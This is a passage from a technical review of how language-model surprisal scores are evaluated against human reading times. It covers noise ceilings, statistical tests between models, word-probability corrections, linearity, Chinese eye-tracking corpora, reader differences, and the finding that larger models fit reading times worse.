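The 2026 BabyLM challenge kept the reading task. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced that the new evaluation would build on the 2025 software. They added a track for models of English, Dutch and Chinese, and merged the image and teacher tracks into the two main ones. According to one entry's paper, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the human-likeness group for the English tracks now consists of reading and age of acquisition. If the total is an average of these two, each point of delta R-squared counts for twice as much as in a four-task average, though an 8-point range would still move the total by only 4 points. The paper calls the reading scores "correlations", as the organisers did in 2025.

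In one entry, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) trained some of their models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. The extra objective pushes a model to compress what it has read so far into a summary. The idea comes partly from a theory that people must do the same because their memory for exact words fades quickly. These models explained more variance in human reading measures than models trained only to predict the next token. They also improved on five of the seven language-processing tasks. The model's architecture mattered more for grammar.

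### Brain-Score's benchmark and the noise ceiling

Brain-Score Language grew out of a 2021 study in which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings and with the self-paced reading times from Natural Stories. For reading times, they fitted a regression from each model's internal activations to the human data and correlated its predictions with held-out reading times. The platform's reading benchmark correlates the model's surprisals directly with the reading times. Neither version subtracts a baseline of word length and frequency, so a model's score partly reflects slowdowns that word frequency alone would predict. A Brain-Score result can therefore be much higher than a delta R-squared for the same model and the same readers.

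The platform also divides the raw correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best result any model could achieve. If a model's correlation is 0.40 and the ceiling is 0.80, its score is 0.50. The ceiling is necessary because much of the variation in reading times has nothing to do with the words. Readers differ, and the same reader might spend 280 ms on a word one time and 350 ms another.

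Suppose reading times for single trials, each one reader's time on one word, have a variance of 10,000 ms². Differences between words that all readers share account for 1,000 ms², and the other 9,000 ms² is noise. Suppose also that a language model's surprisal explains 100 ms² of the shared variance that the baseline does not. On single trials, delta R-squared is then 100 / 10,000, or 0.01. A model that perfectly predicted the shared differences would explain 1,000 / 10,000, so the ceiling on R-squared is 0.10.

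Suppose the analyst instead averages the times of 50 readers for each word. If the noise is independent from reader to reader, averaging divides its variance by 50, from 9,000 to 180 ms². The variance between words stays at 1,000 ms², so the total is 1,180 ms². Delta R-squared becomes 100 / 1,180, about 0.085, and the ceiling becomes 1,000 / 1,180, about 0.85. Delta R-squared is now more than eight times as high, although the language model, readers and key presses are the same.

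| Readers averaged | Noise variance | Total variance | Delta R² | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single trials) | 9,000 ms² | 10,000 ms² | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 900 ms² | 1,900 ms² | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 180 ms² | 1,180 ms² | 0.085 | 0.85 |
| 181 | 50 ms² | 1,050 ms² | 0.095 | 0.95 |

In every row, surprisal explains a tenth of what a perfect model could explain. Dividing by the ceiling gives this fraction and makes the rows comparable.

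Delta log-likelihood is even more sensitive to averaging. If the baseline predictors explain 500 ms² of variance in this example, the gain per observation is 0.0053 nats on single trials and 0.080 nats after averaging across 50 readers, about fifteen times as much.

The number of readers differs widely between real corpora. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) uses both Natural Stories, with 181 readers, and Dundee, with 10. It keeps each reader's times separate, whereas Kajikawa and colleagues average them, so the two papers' raw scores are on different scales. The same problem affects comparisons within BabyLM, whose baselines score about 9 points on eye-tracking and 3 on self-paced reading. Language models might predict eye movements better than key presses, or the gap might equally reflect a lower ceiling for self-paced reading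 or the difference in spillover.

In practice, analysts don't know how much of the variance is noise and have to estimate it from the readers. A common method splits them into two groups at random, averages each group's times for every word, and correlates the two sets of averages. In the example, each group of 25 readers would have a noise variance of 360 ms², so the expected correlation is 1,000 / 1,360, or 0.735. This is the ceiling for averages of 25 readers. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to a ceiling for all 50:

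2 × 0.735 / (1 + 0.735) = 0.85

This is a ceiling on R-squared. For a benchmark that reports correlations, the ceiling is the square root, about 0.92, which is the correlation a perfect model of the words would have with the averages of 50 readers. The estimate varies somewhat with the random split, so analysts usually repeat the split many times and take the mean. The ceiling applies only to models that treat all readers alike. A regression that accounts for which readers are slow can explain some of the variance that counts as noise here.

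### Testing a gap between two models

A noise ceiling shows how close a score is to the highest one that noise in the data allows, but not whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. If model A scores 0.0145 nats per word and model B scores 0.0135, we can't tell from the ceiling whether A would still be ahead with different words or different readers.

The likelihood-ratio test compares two regressions by their log-likelihoods, and its usual form requires one regression to contain the other. This is the case when an analyst adds surprisal to a baseline, as in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026). The usual form can't compare A with B, because each regression contains a surprisal that the other lacks.

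One solution is to fit a third regression with both surprisals. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) does this to compare cloze probability with GPT-2's surprisal. It fits one regression with each predictor alone and one with both, then measures on new data how much the combined regression improves on each of the others. With two language models, A and B, if adding A's surprisal to B's regression helps but the reverse does not, A's surprisal contains all the useful information in B's and more. If each helps the other, each contains information about readers that the other lacks, which a ranking by total score doesn't show.

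The other solution is to compare the models word by word. For each word, *t*, the analyst takes the difference between the log densities that the two full regressions give to the observed reading time:

dₜ = ln p_A(RTₜ) − ln p_B(RTₜ)

The baseline is the same for both models, so it cancels out. A's lead is the average of these differences, here 0.001 nats. If the models were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour B as A. A paired permutation test therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, recalculates the average, and repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the original average.

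The lead needed to rule out chance depends on how much the differences between the models vary from word to word and how many words there are. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, the standard error of their average is 0.05 divided by the square root of the number of words. For a text the length of Provo, with 2,689 words, that is about 0.00096 nats, so a lead of 0.001 is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. For a text the length of GECO, with 54,364 words, the standard error is about 0.00021 nats, and the same lead is nearly five standard errors.

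This calculation assumes that the words are independent, which they are not. If A is better at predicting text about cricket, it will have an advantage on every sentence of an article about cricket. A more cautious test flips the signs for all the words in a text together. Natural Stories has ten stories, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 / 1,024, or about 0.002. With five texts there would be 32 patterns and a minimum of about 0.06, so the test could not reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, however large the lead.

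The gap between two models also depends on which readers happened to be sampled. Suppose A's lead on Dundee averages 0.001 nats across its ten readers, with a standard deviation of 0.002 between them. A 95 percent confidence interval for the lead among readers in general then runs from about −0.0004 to 0.0024 nats. This includes zero, even though the lead would be highly significant in a word-by-word test that ignored differences between readers.

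Analysts can obtain such intervals by bootstrapping. They draw ten readers at random from the ten, allowing repeats, recalculate the lead, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Drawing texts in the same way shows how much the lead depends on the choice of texts, and drawing readers and texts together accounts for both. EyeBench, by Shubi and colleagues, likewise evaluates its models separately on new readers, new texts, and both at once. A claim that one language model fits people better than another should hold for new readers and new texts together.

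Published results often fall short of it. The main results table for the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, for example, gives scores without intervals. Its eye-tracking data has one average time for each of 1,726 words. If the words are treated as independent, a score of 9.5 points has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, and the five baselines above span only 1.9 points. The error on the gap between two models is probably smaller than the error on either score, because all the models are scored on the same words, but only a paired test could show how much smaller. The organisers should be able to run one, because entrants upload their final model's predictions for each item.

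When papers do report uncertainty, it can be large. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) uses tenfold cross-validation to measure how much different predictors reduce the mean squared error of a regression. For first-pass duration in Provo, surprisal from GPT-2 reduced the error by 50.48, and the best set of GPT-2's internal activations reduced it by 57.92. The paper lists 54.64 and 90.88 beside these averages, apparently as standard deviations across the ten parts of the data. A lead of about 7 is negligible next to that spread. The lead may also partly reflect selection, because the activations came from the best-scoring of the model's 12 layers, and the best of 12 noisy scores tends to be too high.

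The paper marks both results as significant, but this means that each regression did better than one fitted to randomly shuffled reading times. That shows a predictor has some connection with reading, which is much easier to show than that it beats another predictor. Two models can both pass this test, or one can pass and the other narrowly fail, without any reliable difference between them. The paper uses a separate mark for a significant improvement over the baseline, at a threshold of 0.001, and neither result has it. Tests that treat the ten parts as independent also tend to overstate significance somewhat, because any two of the ten regressions share most of the data used to fit them.

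Comparisons of training methods, rather than of finished models, are also affected by chance in training. Training starts from random values, so two runs of the same method produce models with different surprisals. To compare seven variants of one component, Brasoveanu and colleagues trained five models of each, 35 in all, and found that most of the variants were indistinguishable, although a single run of each would still have produced a ranking from first to seventh.

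### Which models can take part

All these scores require the probability a model gives to the word that actually came next. The BabyLM (2026) rules allow any architecture that can assign log-likelihoods or pseudo log-likelihoods to text. Pseudo log-likelihoods are for masked models, which have no natural left-to-right probability. A pseudo log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each token when that token is hidden and predicted from the tokens around it.

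Even with full access to a model, researchers may need to convert its probabilities. The models in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* learn how to divide words into pieces as they train, so they have no fixed list of tokens, and BabyLM's software could not score them directly. The paper uses extra code to convert their output into the quantities each task needs.

Many commercial systems are harder to benchmark because they return text without its probabilities. Others provide probabilities only for the tokens they generate, or for a short list of the most likely candidates at each step. That isn't enough, because researchers need the probabilities of words in a text the model didn't write, and the most informative words are often too improbable to appear in a list of the top 20.

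Researchers could instead ask a system to continue the sentence many times and count how often it gives each word, in effect a cloze test. But as with human volunteers, estimating the probability of a rare word would take too many answers. In practice, reading-time research relies mainly on models whose weights anyone can download. For example, the seven transformer models in the data behind BabyLM's task are GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

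## How much does the score depend on the analyst's choices?

A language model's fit score can change with the reading times used, the baseline, the way each word's probability is calculated, and the assumption about how surprisal affects reading time. The choice of corpus alone can more than double the score. In *Towards a Similarity-adjusted Surprisal Theory* (2024), adding surprisal to the baseline raised log-likelihood by 0.0415 nats on self-paced reading times for passages from the Brown corpus of American English, but by only 0.0160 nats on the eye movements in Dundee. Some other choices barely affect the score but change what researchers can conclude from it.

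### Dividing the credit between frequency and context

Rare words tend to be surprising, so frequency and surprisal predict many of the same slowdowns. Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, examined this overlap in eleven languages, using first-pass durations from MECO and surprisals from the multilingual model mGPT. The correlation between a word's surprisal and its unigram surprisal (its negative log frequency) was 0.57. A linear fit on log frequency would therefore account for about a third (0.57²) of the variance in surprisal.

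The overlap leaves room for different interpretations of the same regression. Opedal and colleagues show this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable a word is in its context than in general:

PMI = unigram surprisal − surprisal

If a linear regression that predicts reading time from unigram surprisal and surprisal supports surprisal theory, it gives equal support to a theory in which effort depends on how strongly a word is associated with its context. This is because surprisal equals unigram surprisal minus PMI, which measures that association. Suppose *banana* has a unigram surprisal of 14 bits and a surprisal of 8 bits after *I purchased a*, so its PMI is 6 bits. A regression that adds 2 ms per bit of unigram surprisal and 3 ms per bit of surprisal predicts 2 × 14 + 3 × 8 = 52 ms of extra reading time. A regression that adds 5 ms per bit of unigram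 surprisal and subtracts 3 ms per bit of PMI predicts 5 × 14 − 3 × 6 = 52 ms. The two regressions also make the same prediction for every other word, so they fit the data equally well, but frequency accounts for 28 ms in the first and 70 ms in the second.

Opedal and colleagues therefore built a predictor that contains only what context adds to frequency. They subtracted from each word's surprisal the part that its frequency predicts. If both variables have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, this gives

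orthogonalized surprisal = surprisal − 0.57 × unigram surprisal

A word that is one standard deviation above average on both surprisal and frequency has an orthogonalized surprisal of 0.43. Orthogonalized surprisal is uncorrelated with frequency, so the analysis attributes to frequency any variation in reading times that both measures could explain.

To measure each predictor's importance, they added the predictors to the regression in every possible order and averaged the extra variance that each one explained when it was added. Suppose frequency alone explains 20 percent of the variance in reading times, surprisal alone explains 14 percent, and both together explain 22 percent, which is consistent with a correlation of 0.57 between the two predictors. The table shows three ways to divide the 22 percent between them.

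| Treatment of the shared part | Frequency | Surprisal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both orders | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| All credited to frequency | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| All credited to surprisal | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

In the real data, orthogonalized surprisal explained far less variance than ordinary surprisal. The regressions as a whole explained 25 to 45 percent of the variance in every language but Korean, and in those ten languages context contributed considerably less than frequency or word length. Opedal and colleagues also tried the opposite assumption, crediting the shared part to surprisal. This puts surprisal ahead in the invented example, but frequency still explained more in most of the real languages. The finding that frequency matters more therefore doesn't depend entirely on how they divided the credit. In June 2025, they corrected their treatment of skipped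 words and reached the same conclusions.

Statisticians have criticised this kind of subtraction because it affects the coefficients in a confusing way. If the analyst replaces surprisal with orthogonalized surprisal in the *banana* regression, its coefficient stays at 3 ms per bit, but the coefficient for frequency changes even though the analyst left that variable alone. Opedal and colleagues reply that they intended this, since the shared effect should go to frequency, and that explained variance measures importance better than a coefficient does. Another objection is that the leftover variable may not correspond to anything real, as with a basketball player's height after removing whatever weight predicts. Opedal and colleagues argue that "what context adds to frequency" is a clearer idea than that, and closer to what surprisal theory is about.

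This argument does not affect the usual fit score. If frequency is already in the baseline, adding surprisal raises R-squared from 0.20 to 0.22 in the example, and adding PMI or orthogonalized surprisal instead would raise it by the same amount. Opedal and colleagues found that the three were also about equally good in regressions that fit curves, where the algebra does not guarantee equal results. The argument matters more for scores without a frequency baseline, such as Brain-Score's correlations, and for claims about how much readers rely on context.

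### Does frequency have an effect of its own?

According to Levy's causal bottleneck, a word's frequency should affect its reading time only by making the word more or less predictable. In 2019 Cory Shain found no effect of frequency beyond that of predictability in naturalistic reading. In 2024, with more data and more flexible regressions, Shain concluded that frequency and predictability have separate effects.

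The apparent frequency effect could mean that the bottleneck claim is wrong, or that the language model's surprisals differ from readers' expectations in a way that frequency helps to correct. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2025 that adding unigram and bigram surprisal to a regression helps more when the main surprisals come from a larger language model. The readers are the same whichever model the analyst uses, so at least part of the effect must depend on the model.

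*Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) found a similar effect for short word sequences, even with surprisal from the full context in the regression. It concludes that classic surprisal theory can't explain this effect, but leaves open whether the cause is imperfect memory for the context, long practice at recognising common sequences, or something else. When computing the fit score, a baseline with bigram surprisal may therefore leave less for the language model to explain than one with word frequency alone. This happened in Fossum and Levy's reanalysis, where the differences between types of grammar disappeared.

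The source of the frequency estimates seems to matter less. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of reading in Spanish, repeated its regression with a second set of word frequencies. The frequency coefficient changed from −0.0293 to −0.0359, but the surprisal coefficient changed only from 0.0127 to 0.0128. With either set, each bit of surprisal adds about 1.3 percent to total reading time, since the regression predicts the logarithm of that time.

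### Calculating a word's probability

For most of the language models in this research, multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens, as in the *cassowary* example, gives a slightly wrong probability for the word. Their tokenizers attach the space between two words to the start of the second word, so a word's own tokens don't mark where it ends. If a tokenizer splits *stalemate* into *stale* and *mate*, for example, the probability of the token *stale* includes the cases in which the word turns out to be *stalemate*.

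In 2024 two pairs of researchers, Oh and Schuler and Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently pointed out the error and proposed similar corrections:

P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(a new word starts after it) / P(a new word starts before it)

The multiplication removes cases in which the word continues. The division corrects for the probability that the model assigns to a continuation of the previous word. The analyst knows that the previous word is complete, so the division scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one.

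Suppose a word's tokens have a probability of 0.02, and the probability that a new word starts is 0.95 before the word and 0.6 after it. The corrected probability is 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.95, or about 0.0126, and the word's surprisal rises from 5.6 to 6.3 bits. The correction divides the next word's probability by the same 0.6, which lowers that word's surprisal by about 0.7 bits. The correction therefore mostly shifts surprisal between neighbouring words and hardly changes the total for a text. Regressions that include the previous word's surprisal can account for some of the shift.

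This may explain why the correction has made so little difference to results. Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses, one of them on reading, and found statistically significant differences in the measured values but no change in the conclusions. In their study of OneStop, Gruteke Klein and colleagues also obtained very similar results with and without the correction.

*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* found a case where the analyst's choice mattered. The study calculated GPT-2's surprisal over four kinds of unit: the model's tokens, single characters, words split by a fixed rule about spaces and punctuation, and words split according to context. A contextual rule can separate the comma from *end* in *end, he said* while keeping *1,000* whole. The researchers then used the raw recordings of 46 people reading MECO's English texts to add up the fixations on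 each unit.

Surprisal significantly improved the prediction of first-pass and total durations for both kinds of word. For characters it gave no significant improvement on any measure, probably because readers rarely fixate a single character. For first fixations on words divided by the fixed rule, surprisal helped significantly when the space was treated as part of the word before it, but not when it was treated as part of the word after it. This choice also determined which word a fixation on the space counted towards, so the two analyses differed in their reading times as well as their surprisals.

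The study criticises both 2024 corrections for making a word's identity depend on its position. The name *Hale* has no space before it in *Hale cited Levy* but does in *Levy cited Hale*, so the corrections treat it as two different units. They also require each character to mark a boundary either always or never, which can't be right for commas and apostrophes. Many studies avoid the problem by discarding words next to punctuation, although punctuation affects how people read.

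One study converted the token model into a model over the chosen units by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that could produce each unit. There can be too many sequences to count, so the study ignored the least probable ones. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) replaced this shortcut with a random sampling method that is correct on average. The estimated surprisal of the corpus fell by 106 nats, which is at most about a tenth of a bit per word for texts of MECO's length, and the published conclusions stayed the same.

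Analysts also decide how much of the preceding text to give the model, and this has a larger effect. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, the standardized effect of surprisal was 0.073 when mGPT was given the previous 20 words, 0.062 with 10, 0.057 with 5 and 0.050 with 3. Even with 3 words, surprisal explained something beyond frequency and length. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, Kajikawa and colleagues found that the fit on four English corpora generally improved with longer contexts, but up to about 20 tokens a shorter context sometimes did better than a slightly longer one. When two language models have different context limits, the difference in their scores can therefore come partly from those limits.

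### Is the effect a straight line?

Most researchers in this field fit regressions in which each additional bit of surprisal adds the same number of milliseconds to reading time. The two main alternatives are that reading time could rise in proportion to the fall in probability itself, or that it could rise faster and faster as surprisal increases. The second would happen if readers guessed words at random, according to their probabilities, until they found the right one. The average number of guesses is one divided by the word's probability, so a word with a probability of 1/4 takes four guesses on average.

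| Fall in probability | Rise in surprisal | Fall as a decimal | Extra guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1/2 to 1/4 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 2 |
| From 1/256 to 1/512 | 1 bit | 0.002 | 256 |

If reading time is linear in surprisal, the two changes in the table slow the reader equally. If it is linear in probability, the first change slows the reader 128 times as much as the second, and differences between rare words hardly affect reading time. With random guessing, the second change slows the reader 128 times as much as the first.

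In 2013, Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found that reading time increased linearly with surprisal in English eye-tracking and self-paced reading data. Wilcox and colleagues came to the same conclusion in their eleven-language study. The largest test, a 2024 study by Shain, Meister and colleagues, analysed over 2.2 million data points from several corpora and also supports a linear relationship.

The main evidence for an effect linear in probability, rather than in surprisal, is a controlled self-paced reading experiment published in 2021 by Trevor Brothers and Gina Kuperberg, who used cloze responses to estimate how predictable the words were. A controlled experiment avoids a problem with corpus studies, where predictable and unpredictable words differ in many other ways. But cloze responses can't distinguish a probability of 1/256 from one of 1/512, which is the range where the two theories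 disagree most. Gruteke Klein and colleagues recount that a later analysis of the same reading times, with probabilities from a language model, found an effect linear in surprisal, so the result depended on how researchers estimated probability.

In 2023, Jacob Hoover and colleagues argued for a steeper effect. They showed that simple processing algorithms based on repeated sampling, like the guessing reader above, take disproportionately longer for surprising words, and they found the same pattern in reading times when they used the better language models. Weijie Xu and colleagues also found steeper-than-linear effects that year, but reported that the shape depended on the language model.

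Gruteke Klein and colleagues tested linearity on OneStop by fitting one regression with a straight line for surprisal and another with a flexible curve, then comparing their gains on new data. In ordinary reading, the curve predicted first-pass duration no better than the line. They used Pythia-70m, which had fitted the reading times best out of 30 language models, and left out words with more than 20 bits of surprisal, so the test does not cover the most surprising words. With some of the models that were best at predicting text, the slope became shallower at high surprisal, whereas Hoover and colleagues found the opposite with better models.

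On this evidence, a straight line is a reasonable default for first-pass durations, and allowing a curve would add little to most scores. Rankings are less secure. If the shape varies between language models, a linear regression could put a model at a disadvantage because its surprisals need rescaling at the high end, even if they order the words as well as another model's. Fitting both a line and a curve for each model would show whether this happens.

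### Choosing a measure, and the case of Chinese

The shape and size of the effect also vary with the reading-time measure. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found that the curves for first-fixation durations flattened at high surprisal. In ordinary reading, the flexible regression predicted these durations better than the linear one did.

Frank and Bod warned in the supplement to their 2011 study that go-past duration may be less suitable for comparison with a word's surprisal, because it includes time spent on earlier words. Rereading may also have causes other than surprisal. Timkey and colleagues compared 409 sets of surprisals with the eye movements of 368 people reading difficult sentences, and found that surprisal approximated the early slowdown well but did not explain the increase in rereading. A language model could therefore score lower on go-past than on first-pass duration even if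 its probabilities are no less like the reader's.

The choice of measure was particularly important in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, a study of Chinese by Zhu, Xu and colleagues (October 2026). Two earlier studies had found that surprisal did not reliably help predict Chinese reading times, which would have made Chinese an exception to surprisal theory. Zhu, Xu and colleagues suspected that the language models and small samples explained these results. One of the earlier studies had used GPT-2 and mGPT, neither of which was trained mainly on Chinese.

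They trained five models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese text, and saved 40 versions of each during training. They compared the surprisals from all 200 versions with eye movements from three corpora: GECO-CN, in which people read a detective novel; HKP, a Hong Kong corpus of news articles; and the Chinese part of MECO.

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a corpus and a language model's tokenizer can divide the same text differently. For example, the corpus divides 这些人才 ("these talented people") into 这些 and 人才, but the tokenizer divides it into 这些人 and 才. Zhu and colleagues merged such sequences into the smallest units whose boundaries appear in both divisions. They could add up the token surprisals and the total reading times within each unit, but not the first-pass durations, because the corpora don't record whether the eyes left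 the unit between fixations on its parts. They therefore dropped the first-pass durations of all units that combined several corpus words, which made up between 10 percent of units (in MECO) and 22 percent (in GECO-CN).

Surprisal improved the prediction of reading times in all three corpora, for all three measures and every saved version of every model. The table gives the total gains in log-likelihood for the middle-sized model (160 million parameters), averaged over the later part of training. The numbers in brackets are these totals divided by the number of reading times.

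| Corpus | Readers | First fixation | First-pass duration | Total duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN | 30 | 579 (0.0017) | 1,206 (0.0048) | 2,506 (0.0072) |
| HKP | 98 | 110 (0.0006) | 227 (0.0014) | 508 (0.0026) |
| MECO | 39 | 40 (0.0015) | 81 (0.0031) | 100 (0.0037) |

In GECO-CN and HKP, the gain for total duration is more than four times the gain for first-fixation duration. A researcher who looked only at first-fixation duration in a small sample could easily miss the effect. In HKP, the plain correlation with surprisal was at most 0.04 for first-fixation duration but reached 0.23 for total duration. The comparison with first-pass duration is less exact because its regressions leave out the merged units.

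Dividing the gain by the number of observations changes the order of the corpora. HKP is well ahead of MECO in total gain, but MECO is ahead in gain per observation, because HKP has about seven times as many observations of total duration. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues compare models only within a corpus. The ranking of models also differed between corpora. Larger models did better on the novel but generally not on the news articles or the encyclopedia-style texts, so if a study had used only one of these corpora, its conclusion about model size would have depended on which one it used.

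### Why people are reading

OneStop can be used to compare ordinary reading with looking for the answer to a question and with rereading. Gruteke Klein and colleagues first calculated surprisal from the preceding words of the paragraph. Surprisal still predicted reading times when people searched for an answer or reread a text, but its gain was significantly smaller in the search than in ordinary reading, and smaller on a second reading than on a first.

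One possible explanation is that these surprisals did not reflect what the readers already knew from the question or the first reading. Gruteke Klein and colleagues therefore gave the language model the same material. For information seeking, they put the question before the paragraph, and for repeated reading, they put a full copy of the paragraph before it. In another version, they added instructions like those the participants had received.

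If surprisal theory is right and the model uses context as people do, adding the question or the earlier copy of the paragraph to the model's context should have made its surprisals predict reading times better. Adding the question made no significant difference to the fit, and adding the earlier copy made it much worse. Because the paragraph was repeated, the model predicted nearly every word with near certainty, so the surprisals fell almost to zero and in most cases no longer predicted reading times. Results were similar with much larger models, including Llama with 70 billion parameters, and when the context included the paragraphs participants had read between the two presentations.

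People evidently don't remember a paragraph word for word after one reading, while a language model with the text in its context can copy it. This difference in memory is enough to explain the poor fit for repeated reading. The poor fit for information seeking is harder to explain, because the question did not make the surprisals fall sharply. Gruteke Klein and colleagues suggest that models may represent the task differently from people, which a new architecture or training method might correct. They also consider that someone looking for an answer may skim a passage because it is irrelevant, even if it is hard to process. That would be more troubling for the theory, because better estimates of surprisal would not account for the time saved.

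A benchmark score depends on the instructions given to participants. Models will score lower on a corpus whose readers knew the questions in advance than on one whose readers didn't, and they may score worst when given the best available description of the reader's context.

### Who is reading

Most scores are also calculated as if surprisal affected all readers in the same way, apart from random variation. Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger (2024), in *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, tested this with 61 native speakers of German who had completed tests of working memory, cognitive control, intelligence and reading fluency. They took surprisals from German versions of five language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mixtral. To measure how uncertain the model's prediction is before each word appears, they also calculated contextual entropy, the probability-weighted average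 surprisal of all the words that could come next.

Their baseline contained surprisal, entropy and a reader's score on one of the tests. They then added an interaction term, the product of the test score and either surprisal or entropy, so that the effect of predictability could vary with the reader's ability. In most cases, this improved the prediction of reading times on new data. People with higher scores were generally less affected by predictability.

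These differences are small. For readers who scored one standard deviation above average on one test of verbal intelligence, the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy was smaller than for average readers by 0.5 to 0.7 percent of reading time. For a word that takes 230 ms, this is less than 2 ms. That is still enough to affect a score that depends on a few milliseconds per word.

The difference may not go in the same direction for all readers. Haller and colleagues cite a study by Yevgeni Berzak and Roger Levy of people reading in a second language, in which more proficient readers were more sensitive to surprisal. A score from one group of readers might therefore be higher or lower than another group's, depending on how the groups differ.

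Haller and colleagues also found that all five language models better predicted the reading times of people with lower verbal intelligence, and they conclude that the models emulate such readers. A simpler explanation is that these readers may react more strongly to unexpected words, even if both groups expect the same ones. As the formula for partial R-squared showed, the score rises with the square of the slope, so a group that slows down more for each bit of surprisal will produce a higher score from the same surprisals. If the effect is 3 ms per bit in one group and 2.5 ms in another, with equal noise, the first group's score will be 44 percent higher.

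## Do better next-word predictors fit reading times better?

As language models get better at predicting text, their fit to reading times improves up to a point and then usually gets worse. Researchers found the improvement first because early studies used small models, and found the decline later, mostly with much larger ones. The turning point varies with the text and the reading-time measure, and in one large corpus it hardly appears.

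### The early rule

Goodkind and Bicknell trained their seven models on the same 0.8 billion words of news. Four were n-gram models, and one was a small LSTM, a neural network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text. The other two mixed the LSTM's probabilities with those of the 5-gram model, one equally and the other with the weights that gave the lowest perplexity (0.71 and 0.29).

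| Model | Perplexity on Dundee | Total gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 291 | 151 |
| Trigram | 191 | 218 |
| 4-gram | 172 | 224 |
| 5-gram | 169 | 228 |
| LSTM | 113 | 231 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 76 | 280 |
| Mixture, best weights | 73 | 284 |

A straight line through these points accounts for 94 percent of the variation in the gains, and each one-point drop in perplexity goes with a gain a little over half a nat higher. There are only seven models, and the bigram model is far from the rest, but the line still accounts for about 84 percent of the variation without it. The LSTM doesn't fit the pattern well. Its perplexity is 56 points lower than the 5-gram model's, but its gain is only 3 nats higher.

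Goodkind and Bicknell assumed that language models were still substantially worse than people at predicting the next word. If so, any improvement should bring a model's probabilities closer to a reader's, and there was no reason to expect the relationship between next-word prediction and fit to reading times to stop being linear.

In *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) tested whether better next-word predictors fit reading times better, using over two dozen models. These included LSTMs, 5-gram models, networks trained on sentences with their grammatical structure marked, and transformers, the architecture of the GPT models, which can draw directly on any earlier word in the context. The largest of the four training sets had 42 million tokens. Models with lower perplexity tended to fit reading times better on Dundee, Natural Stories and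 passages from the Brown corpus. This relationship was statistically significant for three of the training sets and just missed significance for the largest (p = 0.07).

Model architecture mattered as well as perplexity. On Dundee, the n-gram models trained on the two smallest sets had about twice the perplexity of the neural models but a higher average gain. At a given perplexity, deep transformers and n-gram models generally fitted better than LSTMs, especially for eye movements, which agrees with the LSTM's weak results in the table.

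### An exception in Japanese

In *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) tested whether better next-word predictors also fit reading times better outside English. They trained 111 models of English and 111 of Japanese, varying the architecture, the amount of text and the length of training. For first-pass durations in the English Dundee corpus, the rank correlation between perplexity and fit was −0.87, so models with lower perplexity usually fitted better.

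The Japanese data came from a corpus called BCCWJ-EyeTrack. Among models with a perplexity above 400, the correlation between perplexity and fit was −0.68, much as in English. Below 400 it was +0.53, meaning that better predictors tended to fit worse. The best-fitting Japanese model was an LSTM trained on a tenth of the available text for 1,000 parameter updates, while other versions were trained for 100,000.

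The Japanese data had far fewer reading times than the English data, 6,009 against 214,955. Each Japanese reading time also covered a whole phrase, averaging 3.4 tokens, while each English one covered a single word. The figure of 400 can't be applied to English, because perplexity depends on a model's vocabulary. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggested that the downturn occurred because reading difficulty is spread less evenly through Japanese sentences. But within about a year, researchers saw the same downturn in English.

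### The reversal

In 2022, Byung-Doh Oh, Christian Clark and William Schuler found a counterexample to the claim that better next-word predictors fit reading times better. In a side analysis of four sizes of GPT-2, the largest model fitted reading times worst and the smallest fitted them best. The counterexample is strong because the four models share an architecture and training text. The order stayed the same when the baseline included word frequency and when the analysis allowed for spillover.

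Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, extended the test to 17 models from three families: GPT-2 (124 million to 1.6 billion parameters), GPT-Neo and its successors (125 million to 20 billion) and OPT (125 million to 66 billion). They used self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and go-past durations from Dundee. Within each family, larger models fitted reading times worse on both corpora, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. The trend was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and corpus, and nearly so in the sixth, GPT-2 on Natural Stories (p = 0.07).

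The trend is less consistent between model families. OPT models predicted text better than GPT-2 models of about the same size, and they generally fitted reading times better too, so we can't rank models' fit to reading times by perplexity alone. On Dundee, the larger models' regressions had lower log-likelihoods but similar squared errors, because random intercepts for individual words absorbed the extra error. When Oh and Schuler removed those intercepts, the larger models generally had larger errors as well.

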